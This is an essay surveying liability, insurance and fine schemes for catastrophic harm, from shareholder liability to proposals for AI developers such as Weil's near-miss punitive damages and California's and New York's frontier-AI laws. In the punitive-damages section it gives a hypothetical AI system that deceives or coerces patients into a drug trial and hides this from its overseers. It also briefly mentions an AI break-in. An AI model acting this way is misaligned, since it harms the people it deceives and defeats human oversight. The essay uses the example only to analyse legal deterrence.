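Hansmann and Kraakman proposed that when a company cannot pay its victims, each shareholder should pay a share of the shortfall proportional to her holding. They compare this with the rule for ordinary partnerships, under which victims can pursue any partner for the full amount. Suppose a wealthy investor owns 5% of a hotel company, two hoteliers with little money own the rest, and a fire does $200 million more damage than the company can pay for. The investor could owe the whole $200 million under the partnership rule. Proportional liability would limit her share to $10 million, and the victims would not be fully compensated if the hoteliers could not pay theirs.

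Hansmann and Kraakman accept that drawback because the partnership rule would make it very hard to trade shares. Each shareholder would have to track the others' wealth, since she would owe more if they could not pay. With proportional liability, her risk depends only on the size of her holding.

Shares change hands, so the law must also specify which shareholders pay. If it charged whoever held shares when the court ruled, shareholders could sell to people with no money as soon as claims began to arrive. If it charged whoever held them when the harm occurred, courts would struggle to apply the rule to diseases that develop over decades. Hansmann and Kraakman would usually charge whoever held shares when victims filed their claims, or when managers realised that claims were very likely, whichever came first.

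An early investor who had already sold her shares would owe nothing. This may not weaken her incentives much, because buyers who expected to be liable would have paid her less. But someone who thinks she deserves to suffer for funding a reckless project will object that she kept her profit.

Coffee's proposed fine would instead be paid in new shares, which would reduce existing shareholders' stake in the company without requiring more money from them. Oxford Law Blogs (2021) gives the example of a $50 billion company that has to give a victims' fund 15% of its value, or $7.5 billion. To do so, it would issue the fund about 176 new shares for every 1,000 existing ones. The company would keep its cash, so it could still pay its staff and creditors. The article recommends such fines for extraordinary cases, such as companies whose opioids killed hundreds of thousands of people.

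An equity fine can take more from a company than a cash fine could without forcing it to close, but it cannot take more than the company is worth. If a disaster bankrupted the company, new shares would be worthless, so the fine is more useful against earlier misconduct, such as hiding a failed safety test, while the shares have value. It also suits a young company with little cash but a high market value.

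A third design, double liability, was the law for American national banks until 1937. If a bank failed, a shareholder who had put in $100 lost it and could owe another $100. *Shareholder Double Liability and Depositor Losses in Failed National Banks* (Tufts and Tufts, 2021) found that the officials who wound up failed banks demanded $181 million from shareholders and collected $95 million. The share collected ranged from 16% in the District of Columbia to 85% in Delaware. The $95 million made up 16% of what depositors and other uninsured creditors got back.

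Some insiders "sold" their shares to associates who could not pay, on the understanding that the sellers would remain the real owners. Other shareholders held their bank shares through holding companies, but officials could still pursue the shareholders themselves.

Double liability may have done more good before banks failed than after. Of the 14,394 national banks chartered over 72 years, 5,907 closed voluntarily. Tufts and Tufts report that researchers see this as a sign that the policy worked, because the managers of a weak bank often owned many of its shares and had a reason to close it while it could still repay its depositors. The count cannot show how many of those banks would have closed without double liability.

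For the venture above, double liability would hardly matter. It would add at most $1 billion to the shareholders' loss in a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening. That averages out to at most $10 million, while the precaution costs $100 million. The rule was better suited to banks, whose losses were usually closer in size to what shareholders had invested. At the median failed bank, examiners judged that assets equal to 82% of the shareholders' capital were worthless.

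### Shareholders who did nothing wrong

Most shareholders of a large company have no say in how it runs its plants, so it can seem unfair to make them pay for an explosion, particularly if they would owe more than they invested.

Hansmann and Kraakman answer with the example of a company worth $2 billion that does $3 billion of damage. If lack of control excuses the shareholders from paying the last $1 billion, it should also excuse them from the first $2 billion, which they already lose when the company pays. But few people think companies should owe their victims nothing. Hansmann and Kraakman also expect managers to respond to shareholder liability, because a company's share price would fall if it took on a dangerous project. Even if managers ignored the share price, investors would put less money into dangerous industries, so those industries would have fewer companies.

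This is a good reply to someone who accepts corporate liability because of its effects. A retributivist can still object that the shareholders agreed to risk only $2 billion. But people who bought shares after the law changed would have agreed to the larger risk, so the objection applies mainly to those who bought earlier.

One compromise is to hold only investors who knew about the danger liable. This is closer to what each investor deserves, but it gives every investor a reason not to ask about safety, just as heavy corporate penalties can give a company a reason not to investigate itself. LoPucki, in *Against Limited Liability*, would instead hold liable whoever controlled the company at the time of the wrongful act, whether or not they held shares. The teacher would owe nothing, while an investor who ran the company from behind the scenes could not escape liability by selling before the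 disaster. People who control a company are not always culpable, since a careful owner can still have a careless employee, but they can at least do something about the danger.

### Collecting from people who can sell

Hansmann and Kraakman thought that shareholders could usually afford to pay. They doubted that damages would exceed the value of a publicly traded company by more than about five times. At that limit, a small investor with 5% of her $100,000 portfolio in the company would owe $25,000, which would hurt but not ruin her. Institutions already owned 45% of American shares, and most of them could easily pay.

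Their reassurance depends on the figure of five. In the example, the disaster does a hundred times as much damage as the amount invested. Someone who had put $5,000 into the venture would owe $500,000, five times the value of her whole portfolio, and would go bankrupt long before she paid it. Unlimited liability raises the maximum penalty from what the company owns to what its shareholders own. That can be a large increase, but beyond that amount the shareholders are judgment-proof too.

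Grundfest argued in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability* (1992) that financial markets would defeat unlimited shareholder liability. Shares in dangerous companies would tend to end up with people whom courts could not make pay. A company could sell most investors bonds that convert into shares, so that few people held shares when a disaster happened. An investment bank could set up a fund that owned only shares in one dangerous company, and sell investors the returns without the liability. Many small shareholders would owe too little to be worth suing, and foreign ones might live in countries that refused to enforce the debt.

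In *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?* (1992), Hansmann and Kraakman replied that judges could treat the bonds as shares and charge the fund's investors directly. Congress could make small shareholders who refused to pay cover the cost of collecting from them. Foreign shareholders were the hardest case. For dangerous industries, they suggested requiring at least 60% of shareholders to be American residents, institutions with substantial assets in the United States, or investors from countries that let American courts reach them. They admitted that the 60% figure was arbitrary. A company that bought enough insurance could be exempt from the requirement.

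Each reply is plausible, but together they require a good deal of new law, and investors would keep looking for gaps in it. Companies can also avoid liability by contracting out their dangerous work. Hansmann and Kraakman themselves report that after the Exxon Valdez spill, Shell announced plans to hire contractors to carry its crude oil, which would protect it from liability for spills. Their final judgement on their proposal was cautious: "Maybe such a regime would not be worth the candle. Maybe it would."

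Under LoPucki's rule, victims would have fewer people to collect from, since they could usually sue the controllers in a single case instead of pursuing thousands of shareholders. But less money would be available to victims if the controllers were less wealthy than the shareholders as a group.

### Pollution after a court protected parent companies

Some of the clearest evidence on limited liability concerns companies that own other companies. The American Superfund law lets the Environmental Protection Agency charge polluters for cleaning up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million each. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court narrowed when a parent company had to pay for a bankrupt subsidiary's site. The parent was now liable as an operator only if it had run the plant directly. Lower courts in some regions already used a similarly narrow rule, while others had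 charged parents that controlled the subsidiary or could have. The ruling therefore gave parents new protection in some regions and changed little elsewhere.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) used this difference to measure the effect of the protection on plants owned by 6,953 parent companies. Over the next five years, plants in the newly protected regions increased their toxic ground pollution by 5% to 9% compared with the others. Their efforts to reduce pollution by changing their manufacturing methods fell by 15% to 17%. Production and employment did not change noticeably, so the plants seem to have polluted more because they took less care.

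The increase in pollution was concentrated in subsidiaries with weak finances, whose parents were the most likely to need the protection. It was also particularly large at plants with publicly traded parents, which suggests that managers of such companies consider what their shareholders would have to pay. Investors also seem to take this kind of liability into account, since the share prices of parents with a lot to gain from the ruling showed an unusual rise of about 1% around the time of the oral arguments.

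All this fits the argument about the price of capital, but a parent company can give orders to its subsidiary, and the study cannot show that thousands of scattered shareholders would have the same influence. The study also concerns routine pollution, which companies can measure. They may be worse at judging the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

### Bankers who married at the right time

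In nineteenth-century New England, bankers could lose their own property if their banks failed. New laws then protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the laws took effect. Two bankers in the same town could therefore have different amounts to lose depending on when they married.

In *For Richer, for Poorer*, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) compared their banks between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The differences were largest where the laws protected the most property, as with bankers whose wives came from fairly wealthy families. This strengthens the case that liability caused them, because bankers who married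 late for other reasons would not all have had rich wives. But these men ran their banks, so the study is better evidence for LoPucki's proposal than for charging every shareholder.

Research on double liability, which also reached shareholders who did not run the bank, is less favourable. According to the Cato Institute, the evidence on whether it restrained banks is mixed. *Double Liability at Early American Banks* found that banks borrowed more relative to their capital after a rule change made shareholders more liable. This may be because depositors and lenders worried less about a bank's capital when they could also collect from its shareholders, in which case the extra borrowing offset some of the added safety.

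### Losing useful technology

Opponents of shareholder liability fear that it would leave useful inventions unfunded. Hansmann and Kraakman doubted that investors would panic, and pointed out that nearly every adult drives a car despite facing unlimited liability for accidents.

Koudijs and colleagues checked whether bankers' greater liability had reduced investment, using a sample of about 1,000 manufacturing firms from the 1870 census. Steam engines were expensive to install, and firms were more likely to use them in counties with more bank capital. But firms were no more or less likely to use steam if the bankers managing that capital had married before the new laws rather than after. They also found no evidence that limiting bankers' liability increased investment at the county level. The bankers with more to lose were therefore more careful, apparently without holding back steam power.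 By 1870, however, people knew fairly well what a steam engine could do, and lenders might be more cautious about an untried technology.

The worry is stronger when a venture has benefits that investors cannot collect. Suppose that success in the example would bring the public another $20 billion in benefits, perhaps because the venture's medicine saved more lives than its price reflected. On average, this adds $3 billion to the venture's value. Society would now gain from the venture even without the precaution, but investors would refuse to fund it without the precaution if they were liable for all the damage and received none of the extra benefit. Here the precaution solves the problem, because investors would still fund the safer version. If no precaution existed, full liability would prevent a worthwhile project, and a government that wanted it would have to subsidise it or limit the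 investors' liability.

### Investors in AI companies

The gains at stake are especially large for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. One proposal would let people and governments around the world buy shares in these companies, so that many of them would profit if AGI succeeded. Critics find it hard to accept that this would still leave outsized gains to founders and early investors, who they believe made human extinction more likely. Supporters reply that there should be a presumption against confiscating the profits of people who invested under the existing rules, and that governments could still tax very large gains more heavily, such as by adding an extra 10% on capital gains above $1 trillion.

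The critics' complaint is mostly about what investors deserve, and it applies to some investors better than others. A person who thought AGI might kill everyone and bought shares to get rich is more culpable than one who thought it was safe. A court would need proof of what the first investor believed before punishing her, but a government can tax both investors without it.

A tax on gains is a weak incentive for safety because it falls only on ventures that succeed. In the example, an extra 10% tax on the shareholders' profit would cut their average gain to $365 million without the precaution and about $267 million with it, so they would still do better without the precaution. A 50% tax would make them lose money on average in both cases. Such taxes could reduce investment in AGI, but they would not reward investors for choosing a careful company. A surprise tax could not influence past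 investments, though it might discourage later investors who expected another.

Some people would also heavily dilute early investors' shares, to stop a few of them from controlling AGI. This resembles Coffee's equity fine, except that no court would have found the company did anything wrong. Its supporters therefore need to justify it by the danger of concentrated power, unless they can show that the investors deserve the loss.

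Under a much harsher proposal, legislators could pass a law making an AI company an "unlimited liability corporation" after it had caused enough harm. Victims could then pursue its chief executive and other decision-makers for everything they owned, and perhaps its employees, lawyers and shareholders too. The main aim is to make executives think now about what angry survivors might do later. Critics reply that the US Constitution forbids laws that declare particular people guilty and punish them without a trial.

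The proposal also mixes desert and incentives and serves neither very well. An executive who hid warnings might deserve to lose everything, but that would not justify ruining a junior employee. Under Hansmann and Kraakman's rule, investors would know in advance how much of the damage they would owe and could account for it when buying shares. But they cannot easily price the chance that a future legislature will be furious with one particular company, and if the disaster left no survivors, nobody could pass the law.

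Extinction Bounties, a website that advocates fines for research that could cause human extinction, calls for earlier penalties. *The Goal*, published on the site, describes a system in which anyone who exposed a prohibited AI project would collect the fines paid by the people working on it. Laboratories would need insurance against these fines, which would give insurers a reason to inspect the laboratories. The scheme, adapted from an idea of the economist Robin Hanson, aims mainly to push researchers into other jobs. It would affect investors indirectly, by taking money from the projects they fund.

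Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* starts with Becker's rule that a fine should equal the expected harm divided by the chance of detection. It values each of 8.2 billion lives at $10 million. Even if offenders were certain to be caught, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would require a fine of $82 billion, and a one-in-a-hundred chance would require $820 trillion. It accepts that nobody could pay such sums, but argues that much smaller fines would be enough, because a talented graduate with many other careers open to her would be unlikely to choose one that cost her $1 million every time somebody reported her.

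This is persuasive about the graduate, but an investor might accept a single $1 million fine as a minor expense. The website therefore proposes letting bounty hunters claim again, possibly every day, if the work continues. For a laboratory with 1,000 researchers, $1 million per person per day would be $1 billion a day. These fines are not meant to give people what they deserve, since a researcher who believed her work was safe would pay as much as one who expected a catastrophe. The website would also leave the definition of prohibited work "a little fuzzy", which could frighten investors away from harmless projects.

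But repeated fines could deter investors without taking more than their stakes. In the example, the venture costs shareholders $1 billion and, with limited liability, is worth $1.5 billion to them on average. If they saw more than a one-in-three chance that fines would close it before it paid off, they would expect to lose money and wouldn't invest.

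## Penalising the risk before the disaster

Extinction Bounties proposes making people pay for dangerous AI research while they are still alive to do so. Several other proposals share the idea that if nobody could pay for a catastrophe afterwards, the state can charge for the risk beforehand. The obvious charge is the expected harm. A company worth $10 billion that runs a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster would owe $100 million, which it can afford. The proposals differ over who estimates the risk, when the company pays and who gets the money.

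### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes that courts collect the charge after a near miss, a smaller harm that shows a much larger one could have happened. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) describes a hypothetical AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces patients into taking part and conceals this from the people in charge. One hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm and sue.

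Ordinary damages would come to $10 million, or $100,000 for each of the 100 patients. The developer had released a system that deceived people to reach its goal, and could not have known that the deception would come to light in such a limited way. Suppose the jury finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion in damage on average. The expected harm was then $2 billion, so Weil would divide that amount among the patients and award each an additional $20 million in punitive damages.

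In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a general formula for the punitive damages that each plaintiff receives:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the drug trial |
|---|---|---|
| S | Punitive damages for one plaintiff | $20 million |
| N | Expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for | $2 billion |
| CP | The plaintiff's own compensatory damages | $100,000 |
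| CT | Total expected harm for which the developer could pay compensation | $10 million |
| EP | How far precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe | Equal to EA, because all the patients suffered the same kind of injury |
| EA | The average of EP over all the harm in CT | Equal to EP |

EP is an elasticity. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If the same precautions reduce that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. Suppose the system also makes billing errors that cost 100 other people $100,000 each, and that EP is 1 for the patients but 0.2 for the victims of billing errors. The average EP is 0.6. Each patient then gets about $16.7 million and each billing victim about $3.3 million, for the same total of $2 billion.

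The developer cannot reduce that total just by injuring fewer people. If it halves the number of injured patients in the original example without making a catastrophe less likely, each remaining patient gets $40 million. To pay less in punitive damages, it has to reduce N or prevent every injury that anyone could sue over.

Weil also considers a system that creates a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Daniel Filan notes that US regulators value a life at about $10 million. At that value, the award for a one-in-a-million risk to eight billion people would be $80 billion, nearly the same as Extinction Bounties' fine for that risk.

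Even this tiny risk could therefore lead to an award that most companies could not pay. A company worth $10 billion would lose everything whether the chance of extinction was one in eight million or one in a thousand, so the threat of punitive damages would give it no reason to reduce the chance from one in a thousand to one in a million. Charging for risk in advance raises the level of danger at which the penalty ceiling matters, but does not remove the ceiling.

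The award may also have to be larger than N. Weil defines CT as the compensable harm a developer should have *expected*, but he suggests that courts could estimate it from the harm the system actually did, which can be very different. Suppose the drug trial had only a one-in-ten chance of going wrong in this way. A developer who would owe $2 billion if it did would expect to pay only $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk. The award would have to be $20 billion to make the expected payment $2 billion. This is Becker's division by the chance of punishment again, and it would raise the award in the extinction example to $800 billion.

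### Objections from courts and from missing near misses

American courts would not currently make such awards. Weil acknowledges that these courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and that they worry about due process when the damages are a high multiple of compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that multiples of ten or more would rarely be constitutional, and the multiple in the drug trial is 200.

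Weil replies that some precedents support high multiples. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld an award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the company's scheme could have cost its intended victim far more. In that case the intended victim was the one suing, whereas the patients would collect money for a danger to everyone. Weil also argues that punitive damages exist to deter people when compensation alone deters too little. State courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of recklessness, as Weil notes, but they could not override the constitutional limit.

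Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects on practical grounds that courts' ad hoc estimates of the risk would vary widely from case to case, and that developers might find it safer to spend money on lawyers than on safety. Weil answers that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of the risk, even if nobody states it. A jury would at least know how one system had failed, while a regulator has to write rules before anything has gone wrong.

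Weil suggests that experts test a system for particular routes to catastrophe. For each route, they would estimate the chance that the system is capable of following it, and the chance that it would do so if capable. If those chances are 10% and 1%, and the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, that route adds $1 billion to N. The total would be a minimum, because the experts may have missed other routes. Weil wants juries to use the estimate a reasonable person would have made before release, and not to raise it simply because something went wrong. However, the way the system failed may show what its developer should have known.

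Weil told Filan that juries' estimates could be rough as long as they were not consistently too high or too low. But even unbiased errors reduce deterrence when a company cannot pay the higher awards. Suppose the right award is $20 billion, but half of juries award $5 billion and the other half award $35 billion. A company worth $10 billion would lose $5 billion in half of cases and its full $10 billion in the rest, for an average of $7.5 billion. If every jury awarded $20 billion, the company would always lose $10 billion.

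A developer might also learn to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, it could train its system not to deceive patients in drug trials but leave the cause of the deception alone. The elasticities in Weil's formula are meant to address this by giving more money to victims whose injuries are closely connected with the larger danger. But the formula compares each elasticity only with the average. If every near miss is only weakly connected with the catastrophe, the ratio is still about 1 and the developer still owes N. It can then escape the whole charge by preventing the near misses, even though this hardly reduces the danger.

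Some catastrophes may come without any near miss, and Weil accepts in *The limits of liability* (2024) that his proposal would not work for them. If developers and their insurers were confident that no near miss would reach a court, they could ignore the threat of penalties. Weil sees no strong reason to expect this, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that AI systems can do limited harm in alarming ways before they do anything worse. But one incident cannot show that every catastrophe would come with a warning.

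Weil also thinks liability would have little influence on governments that developed AI themselves, since officials respond more to politics than to damages. Developers might move to countries with weaker laws, and victims might be unable to collect from a foreign company with few local assets. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments, but he doubts they are practical.

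### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also make developers buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous systems. A developer could not release a system unless an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough money instead. The insurer would charge for the risk from the day of release, before any near miss. This would help with developers who underestimate the danger, because the insurer would decide how much to charge for it.

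The company in the earlier example is worth $10 billion and could spend $500 million to cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.1%. If the law required it to insure against the full loss and the insurer could check the precaution, a fair premium would fall from $1 billion to $100 million, so the company would save $400 million after paying for the precaution.

But no insurer sells that much cover. Weil told Filan that policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, and Trout estimates that even a company with several policies could get no more than $20 billion. With $20 billion of cover and its own $10 billion at stake, the company in the example would still skip the $500 million precaution, because taking it would save only $270 million.

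Compulsory cover can work when the harm is small enough to insure. Oil and gas producers in Texas are supposed to plug their wells when production ends, because an unplugged well can pollute groundwater. But a small producer could go bankrupt and leave the state to plug its wells. In the early 2000s Texas tightened its rules so that most producers had to provide a bond of between $25,000 and $250,000, depending on how many wells they had. An insurer that sold a producer a bond would have to pay if the producer failed to clean up.

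Trout cites the economist Judson Boomhower's study of this change, *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve conduct. Boomhower found that small producers caused substantially less environmental damage after the change and produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. This shift probably made the public in Texas safer, though it was unclear whether the same was true when Arthur Andersen collapsed and its work moved to rivals.

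Unplugged wells are common, though, and insurers know roughly what it costs to plug one. Trout's review of other research finds that insurance against frequent, minor pollution has sometimes made companies less careful, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have made them more careful. That is encouraging for larger harms, but even oil spills are a familiar kind of accident, so the finding may not hold for unfamiliar ones.

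### The nuclear precedent

The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear operators to carry insurance and limits their liability. Each power plant site now needs $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. The two layers together provide about $16 billion, and operators owe nothing beyond that. Congress would have to decide how to help the remaining victims. The Tokyo District Court ordered TEPCO's former executives to pay nearly six times that $16 billion.

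The government originally provided much of the cover and charged a fee based on a plant's maximum power output. As Trout points out, this gave an operator no reason to take more care once it had chosen the size of its plant. Private insurers have done better. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on the compulsory liability cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and uses the results to set premiums.

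Nuclear companies also inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. When one company ignored its warnings, the institute showed them to the company's board and the government regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes this as part of a successful precedent for AI. It is hard to say how much insurance contributed, because nuclear companies also face strict government regulation and fear that one accident could ruin the whole industry.

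Trout proposes that AI developers alone be strictly liable for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. They would have to carry insurance, and the law would limit what they could owe. He argues that bankruptcy already limits liability, so a legal limit well above what a developer could pay does little harm and makes insurance affordable. He doubts that raising the limit much above about $200 billion would make developers more careful, though it might lead them to develop less AI.

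Weil thinks Price-Anderson is a bad model for AI. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so society can reasonably take over the risk of the largest accidents. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe, so Weil wants developers to bear as much of the risk from their systems as possible. If Trout is wrong and a higher limit would reduce development, the reduction might even be an advantage, since Shavell's example of the nuclear utility showed that some dangerous projects should not go ahead at all. In Weil's view, a developer that stops because it cannot bear the risk has made the right decision.

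### Would insurers make AI safer?

In his 2025 article on regulation by insurance, Trout asks how badly companies' incentives in an industry fall short without insurance, and whether insurers would have both the means and the motive to improve them.

He gives several reasons why AI companies do too little to prevent harm. They are racing for market share, and a company that pays for safety research shares the benefit with its rivals. Their founders may be overconfident, and the company that builds the most powerful system first may be the one that most underestimated the danger. A serious accident could also damage the whole industry's reputation, and each company has too little reason to prevent one because its rivals would bear part of that damage.

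Lack of money mattered less than Trout had expected. In 2025 he judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could all survive a bill for $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers could cover, while many startups could not. OpenAI was a doubtful case, although investors had just valued it at $300 billion. By September 2026 it was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep even $80 billion in cash for accidents. He expects insurance to help mainly by giving a more cautious organisation a say in how companies manage risk.

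Insurers do not always use that influence well. Some have helped customers avoid lawsuits instead of accidents, for example by hiring lawyers who hide damaging information. They take more care with a few large policies than with many small ones, and with catastrophes than with routine claims. They also cope better with dangers they have anticipated. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, while business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily.

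Trout uses these findings to compare two possible laws. The first would require many AI companies to buy about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm, but insurers could exclude catastrophes and large developers could use insurance companies they owned. He thinks this law would achieve almost nothing. The second, which he considers better, would require only the few most advanced developers to buy cover, but they would need at least $2 billion of it for particular catastrophes, such as those involving biological weapons or critical infrastructure. They could not insure themselves.

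Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars of such risks for a premium of 6% to 10% of that amount. He expects that none would voluntarily cover more than about $500 million. The government could encourage developers to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, or force existing insurers to share the risk. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members and would have a direct interest in preventing accidents, since the members would bear one another's losses.

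This is a plausible way to get more inspections, and evidence from the nuclear industry supports it. But an insurer with a $2 billion policy has the same limited incentives as a company worth $2 billion. It would want precautions that prevent accidents, but not ones that only make a large accident smaller. The scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff also doubt that insurers could tell which AI companies are safer. Trout accepts much of this, but replies that insurers could refuse to cover developers that lack certain protections, and that even crude premiums would discourage some risky activity.

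### Charging the industry, or paying everyone in advance

Other proposals would raise more money than one company and its insurers can provide. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Ben Gil Friedman (2025) proposes that when one leading AI company causes a catastrophe and cannot cover the damage, the others should pay the rest. Riskier companies would pay more, under a formula that might use their computing power, the size of their models and their revenue from AI. Suppose a company worth $10 billion does $100 billion of damage, leaving $90 billion for its four rivals to pay. If the formula gives them shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, they would pay $36 billion, $27 billion, $18 billion and $9 billion.

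Friedman mainly hopes that the threat would make companies watch one another and share safety research that they now have reason to keep to themselves. They could agree on safety standards and outside audits, with an exemption from competition law if necessary. This scheme is the second layer of Price-Anderson without its limit of $158 million per reactor.

A company might take more risks if it knew that its rivals would pay. Friedman's simplest answer is that they would pay only after the company responsible had lost everything, so it would have as much to lose as it does now. Its rivals would have more to lose and so more reason to stop it, but they might not be able to. A nuclear operator could let the industry's inspectors into its plant without giving away a valuable secret, whereas AI companies compete through the systems their rivals would need to inspect. The industry's combined wealth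 is also limited. Friedman cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of COVID-19 to the United States. Together, the largest AI companies might be able to pay the first amount, but probably not the second.

For risks that no insurer can cover, Trout also proposes that the government act as the insurer of last resort and charge developers a fee for each large training run. Officials would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate in a regular survey how likely they are. The fee would rise with the computing power used in the run.

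Developers would have a reason to play down the danger, so Trout would use the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, a survey method in which people give their own answer and also predict what others will say. They earn more if their answer proves more common than people predicted. In theory, a person who expects most others to answer honestly earns the most by doing the same. The calculation of each developer's fee could also exclude that developer's own estimates. Honest experts could still be wrong about a disaster that has never happened.

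Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, with larger government top-ups for projects that attract money from several developers. If a disaster killed everyone, though, the government could not pay out either, so "insurance" would be misleading. Trout acknowledges that a fee for that risk would be a tax on dangerous activity.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns of extinction from AI, proposed a version called "apocalypse insurance" in 2023. Because the dead cannot collect compensation, the developer would have to pay the people it endangers in advance. At $10 million per life, it would owe each person on earth $10 for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, or $80 billion in total, the same as Weil's award. For a 1% chance, it would owe each person $100,000.

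No company could pay $100,000 to everyone on earth, so a charge at that level would amount to a ban. Soares did not expect governments to adopt the idea, but thought that a sane world would make reckless AI development too expensive. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Friedman cites, the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause an extinction-level event at 5%. That estimate covers AI as a whole, but if a single training run accounted for even a ten-thousandth of the danger, the charge for that run would be $400 billion. A government that accepted such estimates would have to forbid most runs, while one that put the chance at one in a billion per run would charge $80 million for each and let them go ahead.

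### Punishment or a price

Weil calls his damages punitive, but a developer could owe them without having done anything blameworthy, because he would drop the requirement of recklessness and make developers strictly liable. Suppose one developer tests its system for months and has good reason to think it will save lives, while another skips the tests because it wants to beat a rival. If a reasonable person would have estimated the same risk for both systems, the two developers would owe the same amount after the same near miss. Anyone who thinks punishment should depend on culpability would want the second developer to be punished more severely.

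The other charges are even less like punishment. Careful developers would have to buy insurance or pay Trout's fee as careless ones would, although they might pay less. Under Friedman's scheme, companies would pay for a disaster that somebody else had caused. All of these charges are closer to prices, because a company that pays may continue the activity and nobody condemns it for doing so.

Like regulation, a price on risk requires no proof of guilt and can exceed what anyone deserves to suffer. But it also implies that the company may take the risk if it can afford to. The taxi driver in Häggström's example could offer each passenger $100,000, the price of a 1% risk of death at $10 million per life. If he then jumped the gap without waiting for their answer, they would still have a serious complaint. Soares's payments raise the same problem, since most of the people who received $10 would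 never have agreed to the risk.

Fining people for something can also change how they think about it. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes an experiment in which some day-care centres in Haifa introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they now saw the extra time as something they could buy, and lateness stayed high after the fine ended. A much larger fine would probably have worked better. But engineers at an AI company may hold back from a dangerous experiment out of conscience, and the company could lose that restraint if its managers came to treat the danger as one more expense.

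In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal economist Robert Cooter argued that officials should use prices when they can measure the harm but do not know how people ought to behave, and sanctions when the reverse is true. Catastrophic risk from AI fits neither case well, because experts disagree enormously about its size and nobody has a reliable list of the precautions a developer should take.

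A developer that hides a failed safety test from its insurer is clearly doing wrong, and a prosecutor can prove the lie without settling the chance of extinction. The lie also makes every charge for risk too low, because the insurer, jury or government has to work from false information. A state could therefore charge developers for the risks they disclose and punish the people who conceal them. Since someone can commit that crime years before any disaster, an ordinary fine or prison sentence might be enough to deter it.

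## Whether penalties can deter AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing that risk and to report serious safety incidents. But a court can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, which a leading developer earns in minutes.

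### Penalties in law and in bills

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's SB 53. Both put their heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, the New York law covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. Developers will have 72 hours to disclose an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $30 million, as Mondaq's *New York Advances Frontier AI Bill* reported. The governor then negotiated amendments that cut the maximum to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

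Some New York lawmakers have proposed a bill, known as RAISE Act 2.0, that would allow fines of $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, according to PYMNTS. The bill would also require a senior officer to certify the company's filings.

The European Union's AI Act ties fines to the size of the company. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the maker of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

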